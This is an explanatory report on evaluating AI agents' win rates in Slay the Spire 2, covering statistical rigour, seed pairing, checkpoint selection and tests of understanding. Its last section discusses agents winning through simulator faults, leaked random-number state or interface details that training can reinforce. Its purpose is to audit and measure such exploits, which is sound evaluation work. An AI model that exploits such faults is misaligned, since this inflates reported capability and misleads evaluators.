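# Whether an agent's win rate on a roguelike deck-building game shows that it understands the game's mechanics

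## The game, the agents that play it, and what the question asks

*Slay the Spire* is a single-player card game from the studio Mega Crit. It is a roguelike deck-builder, a genre in which the game randomly generates each playthrough, death ends the playthrough for good, and the player starts with a small, weak deck and improves it along the way. The sequel, *Slay the Spire 2*, went on sale in March 2026 in early access, so the studio sells an unfinished version and keeps changing it. Researchers use both games to test artificial agents. A playthrough takes several hundred interdependent decisions, chance plays a large part, and researchers can rank agents by the share of playthroughs each one wins.

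By November 2026 that figure had passed 70% for trained programs playing several of the sequel's characters at its highest standard difficulty, where human players who upload their results win at most one game in five. A program could win that often by understanding the game, but it could also rely on habits that work only in the version it trained on, or on help from the software around it. How much the win rate can show depends on what happens in a playthrough, what kind of program is playing, and what "understands the mechanics" means.

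### What happens in a run

A run is one playthrough, from the first floor to death or victory. *AlphaDefect* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the source of most of those high figures, describes the layout of the sequel. The player climbs through three acts. Each act is a branching map of rooms, one room per floor, and ends in a boss fight. A run that reaches the end spans about 50 floors. The player chooses a path through each map, which determines the mix of ordinary fights, harder "elite" fights, events, shops, rest sites and treasure rooms.

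In each turn of a fight, the player draws a hand of cards and has limited energy to play them. Attack cards take hit points (HP) from an enemy. Many skill cards give block, which absorbs damage before it reaches the player's HP. Power cards have lasting effects. Then the enemies act. Each enemy has already shown the player its move for the turn, called its intent.

In an invented example, an enemy with 10 HP left intends to attack for 12. The player has three energy and holds two attacks that deal 6 damage each and two skills that give 5 block each. Each card uses one energy. Playing both attacks kills the enemy before it can act, so block would be wasted. If the enemy has 13 HP instead, the player can't kill it this turn. With two attacks and one skill, the player loses 7 HP and the enemy is left with 1. With one attack and two skills, the player loses only 2 HP, but the enemy is left with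 7 and the fight may last longer. Which play is better depends on the cards still to come, what the enemy does next turn, and how much the player will need the extra 5 HP on later floors.

The player builds the deck between fights. After most fights the game offers several cards, and the player may take one or none. Shops sell and remove cards, rest sites offer either healing or a card upgrade, and events let the player trade HP, gold or cards for other benefits. Relics have permanent effects, while potions work once. Chen and colleagues point out that taking more cards tends to help the player survive the next few floors but often hurts the run as a whole. The last bosses have so much HP that the player needs a deck whose damage keeps growing during the fight, and such a deck can look very different from one that does well early on. So the mechanics include both the arithmetic of a single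 turn and interactions between cards that only become useful thirty floors after the player picked them.

The latest version researchers have used has six playable characters. Each has its own starting deck, starting relic and pool of cards, built around its own mechanics. The Defect channels orbs, while the Silent relies on poison, discarding, and small blades called Shivs. The others are the Ironclad, the Regent, the Necrobinder and the Fool, whom Mega Crit added in version 0.113.0.

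Difficulty comes in Ascension levels, from A0 to A10 in the sequel and up to A20 in the original. Winning at one level unlocks the next for that character, and the handicaps accumulate. AUTOMATON's *『Slay the Spire 2』の超難関アセンション10を「80％クリアできるAI」が誕生* gives smaller gold rewards and stronger enemy attacks as examples; at A10, the player must beat two bosses in a row at the end of the third act. Win rates depend heavily on the level. In *Zero-Search Reinforcement Learning for Slay the Spire 2 with Failure-Driven Restarts*, Chen and Xie (2026; not the Chen behind AlphaDefect) measured one set of agents across the scale. Averaged over five characters, the agents won 80.2% of runs at A0, 22.8% at A9 and 8.05% at A10.

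The player knows which cards remain in the draw pile but not their order, and cannot see upcoming encounters and rewards, the random branches in an enemy's behaviour, or the state of the random-number generators that decide all of these. The generators start from a string called a seed, so the same seed and the same actions give the same run. This lets experimenters test two agents under identical conditions. The risk is that an agent with access to the generators would know its future draws.

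Researchers also use *Balatro*, another single-player roguelike card game. The player scores poker hands to meet a target that rises through eight stages, called antes, and between rounds shops for cards that change how hands score. There are no enemies with intents, so the mechanics mostly concern how scoring effects multiply one another and hardly involve weighing attack against defence.

### Networks that learn by playing

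An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it observes. In the strongest current agents, the policy is a neural network that learned by playing. AlphaDefect, for example, has a separate network for each character, which makes every decision in a run, in and out of combat.

The agent plays in a headless engine, which is the game's own code running without graphics. At each decision, the engine lists everything visible to the player and every legal action. The network receives each card, relic or enemy as an identifier, a row of attributes from the game's data (such as cost, type and keywords) and a set of numerical features. It attaches a learned list of numbers, called an embedding, to the identifier. The engine calculates some of the numerical features in advance, such as the damage a card would do after all modifiers or the HP the player would lose by ending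 the turn now. The network then gives each legal action a score and turns the scores into probabilities. In greedy play, the agent always takes the most probable action.

This input does not include the text printed on the cards, so anything the network has learned about poison came from identifiers, attributes and results.

Chen and colleagues trained the networks with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning method. As the agent plays, the algorithm compares the outcome of each decision with the network's prediction and makes decisions that turned out better than predicted a little more likely. The reward comes mainly from progress, with a small amount for each floor, more for each boss, and the most for winning the run. In the final version of the training setup, half of the engines play full runs and the other half practise fights, restarting from decks and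 HP totals that the agent itself had reached, with new random outcomes. Training took between 1.3 and 6.7 billion decisions for each of the six networks, and none of them trained on human games.

Chen and Xie built a similar agent. They also run the game's compiled code without graphics, train with PPO, and score legal actions from a set of records. Their network has 6.6 million parameters and takes 21 to 27 milliseconds per decision on one processor core. During training they restart episodes from earlier points in the agent's own runs, chosen according to where full runs end in defeat. Their input includes the internal identifier of each enemy's next move as well as the intent shown on screen, so their agent sees slightly more than a human does, which matters for later comparisons.

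### Search at the moment of play

An agent can also simulate possible continuations before it acts. This is called test-time search, and it can be combined with a trained network or hand-written rules.

AlphaDefect uses one form of search in the last two boss fights for the Defect, the Regent and the Silent. When the network's most probable action, the greedy choice, has a probability below 0.9, the search tests up to four candidate actions in simulations. Each simulation reshuffles the draw pile and resets the random-number generators, so that it doesn't use the game's real future. The program plays the candidate, follows the network's greedy choices for 12 more decisions, and scores the resulting position with the network's second output, the value estimate. After at most 32 of these trials, it departs from the greedy choice only if another candidate scores higher by more than two standard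 errors. For the Fool, the Ironclad and the Necrobinder, AlphaDefect uses a tree search for a similar purpose in all boss and elite fights. The gain is modest, between 2.7 and 5.8 percentage points on the main test seeds.

Other agents rely much more on search. Spire Mentor, an open-source agent by Thomas Friedel, uses a trained network to choose cards and routes but runs thousands of simulations per decision in fights. Bottled AI, an agent for the original game, uses no learning. It follows hand-written priorities for cards and routes, and searches over sequences of moves in combat. Its reported win rate at A0 is 20 to 52%, depending on the character.

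Search complicates the question of understanding because the simulator already contains the rules. An agent that finds the right move by running the game forward has used the mechanics correctly, but the knowledge of those mechanics may be in the simulator rather than in anything the agent learned. Bottled AI is the clearest example because it has no learned component.

### Language models in a harness

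To play the game, a language model needs a harness, which is software that shows it the game, stores its notes and carries out its actions. Harnesses differ a lot, which affects what a win rate measures.

*Orak* (2025), a benchmark of several video games including the original *Slay the Spire*, gives the model the game state in a prompt. In combat, the model replies with a short command to end the turn or to play the card at a given position in its hand, on a given target if the card needs one. Chen and Xie wrote a text interface for the sequel that lists the visible state, with full card and relic descriptions, and numbers the legal actions. In their setup, the model sees the current state, its four most recent action notes, and a strategic note of at most 1,200 characters that it updates itself. It cannot consult a wiki or try out moves before choosing one.

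*AgenticSTS* (2026) gives its agent more help. According to The Decoder's *AI agents win at Slay the Spire 2*, the harness discards the chat log and rebuilds the prompt for each decision from five slots: fixed instructions, the current state format with the valid actions, game rules that it looks up, summaries of earlier runs, and a library of tactical advice for recurring situations. Without any of the memory layers, the agent won 3 of 10 runs at A0. With the library of advice it won 6 of 10, whether people had written the advice or the system had generated it from templates. With only ten runs per arm, the difference could easily be luck. If the effect is real, the extra wins come from the library, but ranking models by win rate would attribute them to the model.

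Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, runs the most prominent ranking of this sort. Its benchmark, SpireClimb, has frontier models play *Slay the Spire* and its sequel at their highest difficulties, using screenshots, a computer-use harness and the game's wiki. A summary on the Epoch AI page of Benjamin Ou, who co-wrote the October 2026 report, says that such models could barely beat *Slay the Spire* months earlier, and now win over 90% of runs at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. Chen and colleagues, citing the full report, say the 20% is for the original game at A20, where models also had to kill the Heart, an optional last boss. For the sequel at A10, they give a best win rate of 35%. Chen and Xie caution that Epoch AI's published data do not link to logs of individual runs, so outsiders cannot check them. Results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra conflict between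 setups.

SpireBench, a benchmark by Scott Lowe and Sander Keemink (2026), tests 20 language models on the complete original game at A20. According to Chen and colleagues, Lowe and Keemink found that the frontier models match the average human player but remain far behind experts.

### Where the win rates stand

All the rates below are for *Slay the Spire 2*. When a cell lists several values, they are in the same order as the characters in that row.

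| Player | Version | Difficulty | Runs | Win rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaDefect, greedy (Defect; Regent; Silent) | v0.111.0 | A10 | 1,500; 1,000; 1,000 | 76.7%; 74.1%; 71.3% | Chen and colleagues |
| AlphaDefect, with search (same characters and seeds) | v0.111.0 | A10 | 1,500; 1,000; 1,000 | 80.3%; 77.2%; 74.0% | Chen and colleagues |
| AlphaDefect, greedy (Fool; Ironclad; Necrobinder) | v0.113.1 | A10 | 3,000; 1,000; 1,000 | 62.2%; 67.9%; 63.1% | Chen and colleagues |
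| AlphaDefect, with search (same characters and seeds) | v0.113.1 | A10 | 3,000; 1,000; 1,000 | 68.0%; 73.1%; 67.6% | Chen and colleagues |
| Huang's separate agent, greedy (Silent only) | v0.113.1 | A10 | 3,000 | 81.6% | Chen and colleagues |
| Chen and Xie's networks, no search (mean of five characters) | v0.107.1 | A10 | 12,800 | 8.05% | Chen and Xie |
| Spire Mentor, with search, rerun (mean of five characters) | v0.107.1 | A10 | 2,000 | 8.8% | Chen and Xie |
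| Best language models in SpireClimb | v0.107.1 | A10 | – | up to 35% | Chen and colleagues, citing Epoch AI |
| AgenticSTS with its advice library | – | A0 | 10 | 60% | The Decoder |
| Uploaded human runs (four characters) | v0.111.0 | A10 | about 78,300 | 14.8–19.9% | Chen and colleagues |
| Uploaded human runs (three characters) | v0.113.1 | A10 | about 5,700 | 10.9–13.4% | Chen and colleagues |

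The game versions, seeds and test rules differ between rows, so the gaps between agents are approximate. Sample sizes also differ widely, because a trained network can play thousands of test runs in the time a language model needs for a handful. GPT-6 Astra, for example, took a median of 13.7 seconds per decision in Chen and Xie's interface. Chen and colleagues don't give the number of runs behind the 35% in SpireClimb, so it is hard to say how much chance could have affected it.

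Haobo Huang, one of the AlphaDefect co-authors, built the agent in the fifth row independently of the others. It uses much the same approach, but its win rate with the Silent is about ten points higher than AlphaDefect's on the same version, so even the best-documented system's figures are not the highest an agent can reach. For the original game, reposts from December 2026 credit a program called Amber Eye with winning about 90% of runs at the highest difficulty. That figure can't be compared with these without the developer's own account of the version, the seeds and what information the program had.

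The human rows need care because they cover different groups of players. According to the developers' figures in The Decoder, human players win 16% of runs at A0, the easiest level. The win rate in uploaded runs at A10, the hardest level, is about the same. However, people can play a character at A10 only after winning at every lower level with that character, and only those who choose to upload their runs are counted. Chen and colleagues cite reports that top players win at least 80% of runs at the highest difficulty of both games. Among people with 20 or more uploaded A10 runs on v0.111.0, between 0.9% and 5.1% win that often, depending on the character.

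A player can understand the rules well and still have a low win rate, which counts against reading a win rate as a score for understanding. Most people who lose four A10 runs in five know what block does and what their relics do. They lose because they misjudge risks or build decks that are too weak for the last boss.

The other is the spread in Chen and Xie's own results, where the networks that win 8.05% of games at A10 win 80.2% at A0. Three of the five networks did some extra training at A10 just before release, but the same released networks played at both levels, with the same cards, whose text means the same thing at both. If win rate measured understanding of the mechanics, these networks would have to understand them at A0 and mostly not at A10. Win rate measures how strong a network is relative to the difficulty of the game, and that difficulty can change while the network's knowledge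 stays the same.

### Four claims inside one phrase

"The agent understands the mechanics" can mean at least four things, each requiring different evidence. People tend to shift from the weakest claim to the strongest without noticing.

The weakest is a claim about performance: the agent wins on the distribution that the testers used. Chen and Xie write the quantity down as

J₀ = E[ 1{run won} ],

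where the term in brackets is 1 for a won run and 0 for a lost one, and the average runs over ordinary starts and over the agent's choices. Testers estimate it by playing many seeds that the agent never met in training, and by making sure that no hidden information or fault in the game contributes to the wins. A good result here is worth something. With new maps, new card offers and new draws every time, an agent can't get through on a memorised list of moves. The limit is that every seed deals from the same rulebook. A new seed changes which cards turn up and never changes what a card does, so the test cannot separate an agent that has the rule from one that has a large stock of responses suited to it.

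A stronger claim is that the agent is robust, meaning that it keeps winning when something irrelevant changes. Testers might rename the cards, shuffle the list of legal actions, or move the agent from the headless engine to the released game. If the change only relabels things, a sound policy should pick the relabelled version of the same action. The natural test is a paired comparison. The agent plays the same seeds with and without the change, and testers count the seeds it wins under only one condition. They can also count the individual decisions that change, since differences there take far fewer runs to detect.

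What counts as irrelevant depends on the agent, though. A language model can still read the description of a renamed card. But AlphaDefect's network ties much of what it learns about a card to the card's identifier, so it can't use that knowledge if the identifier in its input is changed. This would be a bit like giving a person a deck printed in an unknown script. If they then played much worse, that would be weak evidence about whether they knew the game.

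Next is adaptation, which means that the agent changes its play correctly when a rule changes. Suppose testers halve the block on a common skill card. The agent should then switch actions in positions where the edit changes the best one, and play as before everywhere else. Testers need to check both kinds of position, because an agent that becomes erratic after any edit also changes its play. The win rate after the edit is a poor guide by itself, since it may drop because the game has become harder for everybody, or hold steady because the edited card seldom decides a run. A sharper test is to check which move the agent chooses in positions where the best move differs under the old and new rules. New characters and patches provide a natural version of this test, but a messier one, because many things change at once and nobody has worked out the right adjustment.

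An adaptation test also has to identify which part of the system adapted. AlphaDefect's engine computes each card's damage after modifiers and passes the result to the network. If someone doubles a card's damage, the number in the input doubles too, and the network can respond sensibly without having represented the rule. The problem is greater for search agents. Once the simulator is updated, the simulated part of their play follows the new rule immediately, while the value estimate at the end of each simulation still reflects training under the old one. A language model receives the change as card text or a looked-up rule, and reading a changed sentence and acting on it looks much closer to what people ordinarily mean by understanding. Researchers can help separate these cases with ablations, in which they remove one input or component and measure how much worse the agent plays.

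The strongest claim is that the agent represents the rule internally and uses that representation to choose its moves. Two agents could play identically in every position tested and still differ in this respect. One might track how much damage an enemy's poison has yet to do, while the other might match positions to similar ones from training. To tell them apart, researchers have to examine the network's internal activity. They can train a probe, a small classifier that tries to read a quantity such as remaining poison damage from that activity. A successful probe shows that the information is there but not that the network uses it, so researchers then have to alter the activity and check whether the agent's choices change as the rule predicts. A language model's written reasons are easier to collect but are weaker evidence, because a fluent explanation may have little to do with what produced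 the move.

Although the claims rise in strength, an agent can fail a weak one and pass a strong one. A language model may read an altered card and adjust its play correctly on that turn, but lose the run because it planned its deck badly. A trained network may win three runs in four, yet keep playing a card the same way after a patch has ruined it. The network would rank far higher by win rate, but the language model might well rank higher on adapting to a changed rule.

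## Checking that the win rate itself is sound

Most later checks compare an agent's win rates, for example before and after a rule change, so an assessor first needs to know how reliable those rates are. A win rate is estimated from a limited number of runs, so chance can change it substantially. The way testers choose the agent and the seeds can also do so.

### What ten runs can show

An agent with a true win rate of 45% will win three or fewer of ten runs about one time in four, and six or more about as often. *AgenticSTS* reports three wins without the memory layers and six with the advice library.

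A Wilson interval measures this uncertainty. It contains every true win rate p for which the observed share of wins, p̂, would be unsurprising in n runs. "Unsurprising" means within 1.96 standard errors, a distance that chance exceeds only about 5% of the time:

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

Solving for p gives the two ends of the interval, with z = 1.96:

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

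For 3 wins in 10, p̂ is 0.3 and z²/2n is 0.192, which add up to 0.492. The part after the ± sign is 0.343 and the divisor is 1.384. The interval therefore runs from (0.492 − 0.343)/1.384 to (0.492 + 0.343)/1.384, or from 10.8% to 60.3%. For 6 wins in 10, it runs from 31.3% to 83.2%. With intervals this wide, the advice library may have helped enormously or not at all.

Many people learn a simpler formula, p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), which is unreliable in small samples. *AgenticSTS* reports that two other language models, given the same stored memory, each lost all five of their runs. For 0 wins in 5 runs, the simpler formula gives a win rate of exactly 0% with no uncertainty, while Wilson's gives a range of 0 to 43%.

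Two intervals can overlap even when the rates really differ, so it is better to test the difference directly, using Fisher's exact test for small samples. In *AgenticSTS*, one setup won three of its ten runs and the other won six. If the setups were equally good, their nine wins would split at least this unevenly by chance about 37% of the time, which is what the paper's p-value of about 0.37 means. Pooling all the setups gives 18 wins in 30 runs with the library and 7 in 20 without it, and p is still about 0.15.

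The setup that won 3 of 10 also had a stricter prompt, so the fairest comparison uses the setup with the fuller prompt and no library. That setup won 4 of 10, and Fisher's exact test on 4 against 6 wins gives a p-value of about 0.66, which is even weaker evidence of a difference.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Testers can work out the necessary sample before they start. They usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and ask for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For true win rates p₁ and p₂ with average p̄, each arm of the comparison needs about

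n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Distinguishing a 30% win rate from a 60% one takes about 42 runs per arm (3.77 / 0.09). Distinguishing 70% from 75% takes about 1,250 (3.12 / 0.0025), roughly thirty times as many, because the gap is one-sixth the size.

This is a serious obstacle for language models. A run in *AgenticSTS* took a median of about 80 minutes, so if runs were played one after another, two arms of 42 runs would take about 112 hours and two arms of 1,250 would take more than four months. In contrast, AlphaDefect's network for the Fool finishes a run in about eight seconds without search.

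A small sample can still rule out a high win rate. Chen and Xie tested GPT-6 Astra with a sequential test, which lets testers stop as soon as the results clearly favour one of two win rates, in this case 34.7% and 10%. Before any game had ended, they decided that 0 wins in 10 games, 1 in 15 or 2 in 19 would favour the lower rate. Astra lost its first ten games, which would happen only about 1.4% of the time if its true win rate were 34.7%. It then lost an eleventh, which puts the upper limit on its win rate in this interface at 24%, with 95% confidence. This rules out a 35% win rate, but the true rate could still be anywhere from near zero to above the average for uploaded human runs.

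Lost runs also end sooner than won ones, so stopping the test at a fixed time and counting only the finished runs understates the win rate. Chen and Xie avoided this by counting games in the order they started, up to the first one still in progress. Crashes raise a similar problem. *AgenticSTS* leaves out games that did not finish, whereas Chen and colleagues counted a run as lost when their search failed on a seed that the network had won without search. Either rule is defensible, but readers need to know which one the testers used.

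### Playing both agents on the same seeds

Some seeds are kinder than others, and a paired comparison keeps either agent from drawing the kinder ones.

Seeds that both agents win, or both lose, give no information about which agent is better. The exact McNemar test therefore uses only the seeds that exactly one agent wins. If the agents are equally strong, either is equally likely to win each of these seeds, as in a fair coin toss. The p-value is the chance that the same number of fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as these seeds did.

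Chen and Xie ran the search-based agent Spire Mentor and their own networks on the same 400 A10 seeds for each character. With the Silent, Spire Mentor won 27 seeds that their network lost, and their network won 9 that Spire Mentor lost. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 0.4% of the time, so Spire Mentor is very probably the better Silent player. With the Necrobinder, the split was 13 to 9, and one at least that uneven would occur by chance about half the time (p = 0.52).

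The saving in runs depends on how often the two agents disagree. Chen and colleagues looked at checkpoints, which are copies of a network saved at different points in its training. Two checkpoints fewer than 50 training updates apart disagreed on 14% of seeds. Had their results been unrelated, a win rate of 73% would imply disagreement on 39%. If D is the share of seeds on which two agents disagree and d is the difference in their win rates, the test needs about

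n = [1.96 √D + 0.84 √(D − d²)]² / d²

shared seeds. With D = 0.14 and d = 0.05, that is about 440 shared seeds, in place of 1,250 runs per arm. With D = 0.40, which is what unrelated results would give at win rates of 70% and 75%, the formula returns about 1,250 and pairing saves nothing.

The 14% comes from two nearly identical networks, and less similar agents can disagree much more often. In Chen and Xie's comparison, Spire Mentor and their Ironclad network disagreed on 74 of 400 seeds, compared with about 102 expected if their results were unrelated. For the Regent they disagreed on 69, almost exactly the number expected from unrelated results. Using the same seeds for both agents therefore made the Ironclad comparison somewhat better but didn't help the Regent comparison.

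Pairing results by seed works best when two versions of an agent play most of the run identically. AlphaDefect's Defect network plays the same moves with and without search until the two boss fights that end the run. Over 1,500 shared seeds, Chen and colleagues estimated that search raised the win rate by 3.6 points, with an interval from 2.1 to 5.1. Treating the results as two separate samples would have widened the interval to about 0.7 to 6.5.

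Pairing runs by seed fails when the two conditions have different rules. A seed fixes only the random numbers, and the rules turn those into maps, enemies and card offers. If a patch adds cards to a pool, a number that used to produce one card may now produce another, and the two runs increasingly differ from then on. Sharing a seed then does little to make the runs similar, so the required sample rises back towards 1,250 runs per condition.

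The new rules may also make the game harder for every agent. To allow for this, testers can have two agents play the same seeds under each set of rules, then compare the gap between their win rates across the rule sets. If a change only renames things, each seed still produces the same run, so testers can pair runs by seed across the two versions as usual.

AlphaDefect's comparison across game versions can't establish whether its Defect network kept its full strength after the patch. The network won 76.7% of runs on v0.111.0 and 76.9% on v0.113.1, but on different seeds. The interval for the change runs from a loss of 3.2 percentage points to a gain of 3.6, so the results don't rule out a loss of a few points.

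### Choosing the winner inflates its score

Developers save many checkpoints during training and usually keep the one that wins most often on a set of test seeds. Each checkpoint's score depends partly on luck with those seeds, and the top scorer tends to have had good luck that won't carry over to new ones. If the developers report the score from the same seeds they used to choose the checkpoint, it will tend to overstate the true win rate.

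Haobo Huang's larger network for the Silent shows how picking the best of several evaluations can inflate a win rate. Across 17 hourly evaluations on 300 development seeds, the average win rate was 80.3% and the best was 83.7%. The network chosen for that best score won 81.6% of games on 3,000 fresh seeds, about two points less. It may well still be a little better than the versions evaluated around it.

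Chen and Xie never report a checkpoint's result on seeds they used to choose it, and one of their experiments shows why. They gave each of their five networks a little more training at A10 and replaced the old network only if the new one won more of 256 development games. For the Ironclad, wins rose from 26 to 41 (10% to 16%). The improvement did not carry over to 1,024 separate test seeds, where the old network won 128 games (12.5%) and the new one won 121 (11.8%).

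The Regent's improvement held up for one more stage of testing. On 1,024 test seeds that nobody had used to choose the network, wins rose from 118 to 148, with a p-value of 0.018. But testing five characters made a striking result more likely to occur by chance, and correcting for five comparisons raised the p-value to 0.088. Chen and Xie then played 2,048 new seeds, on which the old network won 251 and the new one 252. The two networks had different results on 305 of these seeds, of which the new one won 153 and the old one 152.

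A new network can also seem better because the old one was unlucky on the test seeds. After a longer round of training, the new Ironclad network beat the old one by 138 wins to 99 on 1,024 seeds (p = 0.003). On 2,048 new seeds, it won by 268 to 247, a difference that chance could easily explain. The old network had won only 9.7% of the first set, against 12.1% of the second. Training for three times as long again produced a gain that held up on 2,560 fresh seeds, with 399 wins against 317.

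AlphaDefect's headline figures could have been inflated in the same way, because Chen and colleagues had made some of their choices using the test seeds. So after all choices were final, they drew a new pool of seeds and retested five of the networks on the first 1,000. All the win rates below are for greedy play.

| Character | What they chose using the first test seeds | First result | Fresh seeds |
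|---|---|---|---|
| Defect | nothing | 76.7% | 77.8% |
| Regent | the group of networks it learned to imitate | 74.1% | 74.9% |
| Silent | the network | 71.3% | 71.2% |
| Fool | the network and the search setting | 62.2% | 62.5% |
| Ironclad | nothing | 67.9% | 66.5% |

Every retest came within two points of the first result. The largest shifts were for the Defect and the Ironclad, whose seeds had not been used to make any choices, so these shifts look like ordinary noise. Each test used at least 1,000 seeds, so luck could favour a particular checkpoint less than it could in Chen and Xie's 256 development games. But the Fool's gain from search fell from 5.8 points to 4.2. Choosing the search setting on the original seeds would cause such a drop, though the two intervals overlap.

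So the high greedy win rates are not a product of selection on the test seeds, and the claim about performance stands.

### Seeds, checkpoints and training runs

A Wilson interval accounts only for luck in the draw of seeds for one fixed network. At AlphaDefect's win rate, 1,000 seeds give a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. The interval doesn't account for the possibility that the network came from an unusually good point in training or an unusually good training run.

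Checkpoints vary more than their averages suggest. Chen and colleagues compared 15 checkpoints of the Defect agent, spread over about 8,000 updates, after its progress had levelled off. On 783 of 1,000 seeds, some checkpoints won and others lost. That number would be zero if the checkpoints had all played alike, and about 990 if their results had been unrelated.

Two checkpoints' runs seem to diverge when they choose differently between two nearly tied best actions, typically in an early fight, and the difference grows over the rest of the run. Even a change of hardware can alter such a choice. When Chen and colleagues replayed 48 Ironclad runs on a CPU after first playing them on a GPU, three ended differently.

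These checkpoints have presumably learned much the same things about the game, yet on most seeds at least one wins and at least one loses. A win on a particular seed is therefore poor evidence that the agent understood what that run required. The overall win rates varied much less, with a standard deviation of about 1.2 points between checkpoints. Part of that spread is chance, because two equally strong networks that get different results on 140 seeds will seldom win exactly 70 each.

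Training runs can differ far more. Chen and Xie trained three Silent networks from scratch at A0 with the same method and amount of training, changing only the random starting weights. On the same 1,024 games, the three won 114, 28 and 29. The best network's Wilson interval is far above the other two, even though its training method was no better. The runs were short, which may have exaggerated the differences. When Chen and Xie repeated one of their later rounds of training, starting from networks that were already good, the results were closer, with 313 and 330 wins in 2,048 games for the Ironclad and 176 and 156 for the Defect.

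AlphaDefect has one training run per character, so its published figures can't show how much the results of a second run would differ. Testers can check that a particular saved network wins about 77% of its games by playing it on enough fresh seeds. But to show that the training method produces networks of that strength, they need several training runs, however many seeds they use. Whether an agent understands the mechanics is a question about a particular network, but researchers have to repeat the training if they want to claim that this kind of training leads to understanding.

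Researchers studying other games follow similar rules. *A Gold-Standard Study of What Makes a Lightweight Game-Playing Agent Strong* (2026), which measures agents by their win rate against a fixed expert opponent, uses 2,000 games for its main results. Its broader sweeps use 400 to 600 games per setting, which is enough to tell good settings from bad ones but not to distinguish settings that are close to each other. When it compares several training runs, it reports the average of the middle half rather than the best run.

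### What a reported win rate must state

- The game version, character and Ascension level, and whether the agent played greedily or with search.
- The number of wins and runs, with an interval, and how the testers decided when to stop and what to do with crashed or unfinished runs.
- Where the seeds came from, and whether anyone had used them to train the agent or to choose its checkpoint, prompt or search settings.
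- For a comparison, whether both agents played the same seeds under the same rules, and how many seeds each won alone.
- How many checkpoints and separate training runs the testers evaluated, and how they chose the one they report.

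## Finding wins that come from faults, leaks or the interface

A statistically sound win rate can still include wins that the agent could not have achieved in the real game with only a human player's information. An exploit is a way of winning that depends on a fault in the game or its simulator, on information the player isn't meant to have, or on a detail of the interface. To tell an exploit from good play, testers can ask whether the agent would still have won without the fault or the information.

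The agent's intentions don't matter here. A network can come to rely on a fault simply because the fault kept paying during training.

This test is hard to apply to a single run, because a repair that takes effect on floor 5 changes everything after it. It works better on the win rate. Testers repair the fault, replay many seeds and measure how many percentage points the win rate falls. They also need a standard for what counts as a fault. They can judge a simulator against the released game, and the released game by what its developer treats as a bug. A patch that weakens a strong card for balance changes the rules rather than fixing a bug, so earlier wins with that card weren't exploits.

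### Is an infinite combination an exploit?

Some cards draw more cards, and others give back energy. With a small enough deck, a player can sometimes combine these cards into a loop that restores the cards and energy it uses. A hypothetical four-card loop deals 4 damage each time. The player repeats it 100 times and kills a boss with 400 HP before it can act.

This win passes the test because there is no fault to repair and the player used only what was on screen. It also takes skill, since the player has to recognise the pieces many floors earlier, turn down cards that would get in the way and pay to remove others. Mega Crit seems happy with long chains of cards, though not necessarily endless ones, since the game awards a badge for playing 20 cards in a single turn, according to OP.GG's *Major Update #2*, a copy of the patch notes for v0.107.1.

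The case against counting such wins is that if an agent wins nearly every run with the same dominant loop, its win rate shows that it can build that loop but shows very little about how it handles the rest of the game.

Epoch AI ran into this problem with a different card-based game. Its *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes a benchmark in which language models play an obscure wilderness board game ten times, taking notes as they go. A model's score is the number of objectives, out of 21, that it completes in the better of its last two playthroughs. Damage takes the form of fatigue, which moves cards from the top of the player's deck to a separate stack. An in-game day ends when the deck runs out, so the deck serves as health, time and resources at once.

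GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on over half its attempts by exploiting a single overpowered card, Epoch AI reported in October 2026. The card lets a player bypass much of the game's strategy, including fatigue management and efficient travel. Epoch AI had banned it on 22 September because it wanted to measure how well models learn the whole game, not whether they can find "one weird trick". It also deleted the card from the reference files that models can read. Epoch AI doesn't name the card in its methodology notes, but it calls the strategy "a legitimate approach", which the best player in the human comparison group also used.

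Astra's perfect scores weren't exploits by the repair test. The ban changed the game so that the score would depend on more of it, rather than repairing a fault. Earlier models had played the card without getting its full benefit, and when Epoch AI removed it, several other leading models scored about as well as before. Epoch AI plans to run new models both with and without the card, which would be sensible for *Slay the Spire* too. The unrestricted score measures performance, and banning the cards an agent relies on most can test how much else it can do.

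### When the simulator is wrong

Spire Mentor provides the clearest case of a simulator fault affecting a published win rate. Its author reported an average win rate of 14.0% at A10, from 500 runs with each of five characters. The simulator wrongly granted rewards after the first of the two final bosses, so an agent could enter the last fight stronger than the rules allow. The author later fixed the fault. When Chen and Xie ran Spire Mentor in their own host program, which runs the game's compiled code, it won 8.8% of 2,000 runs.

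The gap is too large to be chance, but the extra rewards may not explain all of it, because the two tests differed in several other ways. They used different seeds. In the host, Chen and Xie's own network made the card choices that some cards require during combat, between 8 and 39 per run. The search also rebuilt its tree from the board at every decision, left out some of Spire Mentor's extra settings for the Ironclad, and skipped one rare event.

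The Ironclad's results suggest that these other differences matter a lot. Spire Mentor's newer Ironclad agent won 30.0% of 400 runs on the corrected engine. Spire Mentor's Ironclad agent won 16.8% of 400 runs in Chen and Xie's host, with the same number of simulations per decision. If both tests used the same network, as seems likely, something other than the reward fault lowered its win rate by about 13 percentage points, since neither engine had that fault. To isolate the fault's effect, someone would have to run one version of Spire Mentor on the same seeds with and without the extra rewards.

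Some simulator faults are much harder to notice. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, had the language model Claude Opus 4.6 write simplified text versions of *Slay the Spire* and *Balatro*. A METR researcher played each for about two hours and found them mostly playable. Several of their faults would help a player. One shop in the *Slay the Spire* copy allowed two card removals in one visit, and the *Balatro* copy sold two vouchers (permanent upgrades) per ante instead of one.

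Four months later, the researcher looked again at the *Slay the Spire* copy and found more problems that the first scoring had missed. Most take long play, close examination or an experienced player to notice. An agent that makes billions of decisions in a simulator explores it far more thoroughly than a person can in two hours, and training will reinforce the use of any fault that helps it win.

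### Comparing the simulator with the game

Running the game's own compiled code avoids most of these faults. But to run it without graphics, Chen and Xie had to patch the code, including about 500 methods that touch the interface. They have checked only selected cases against the live game.

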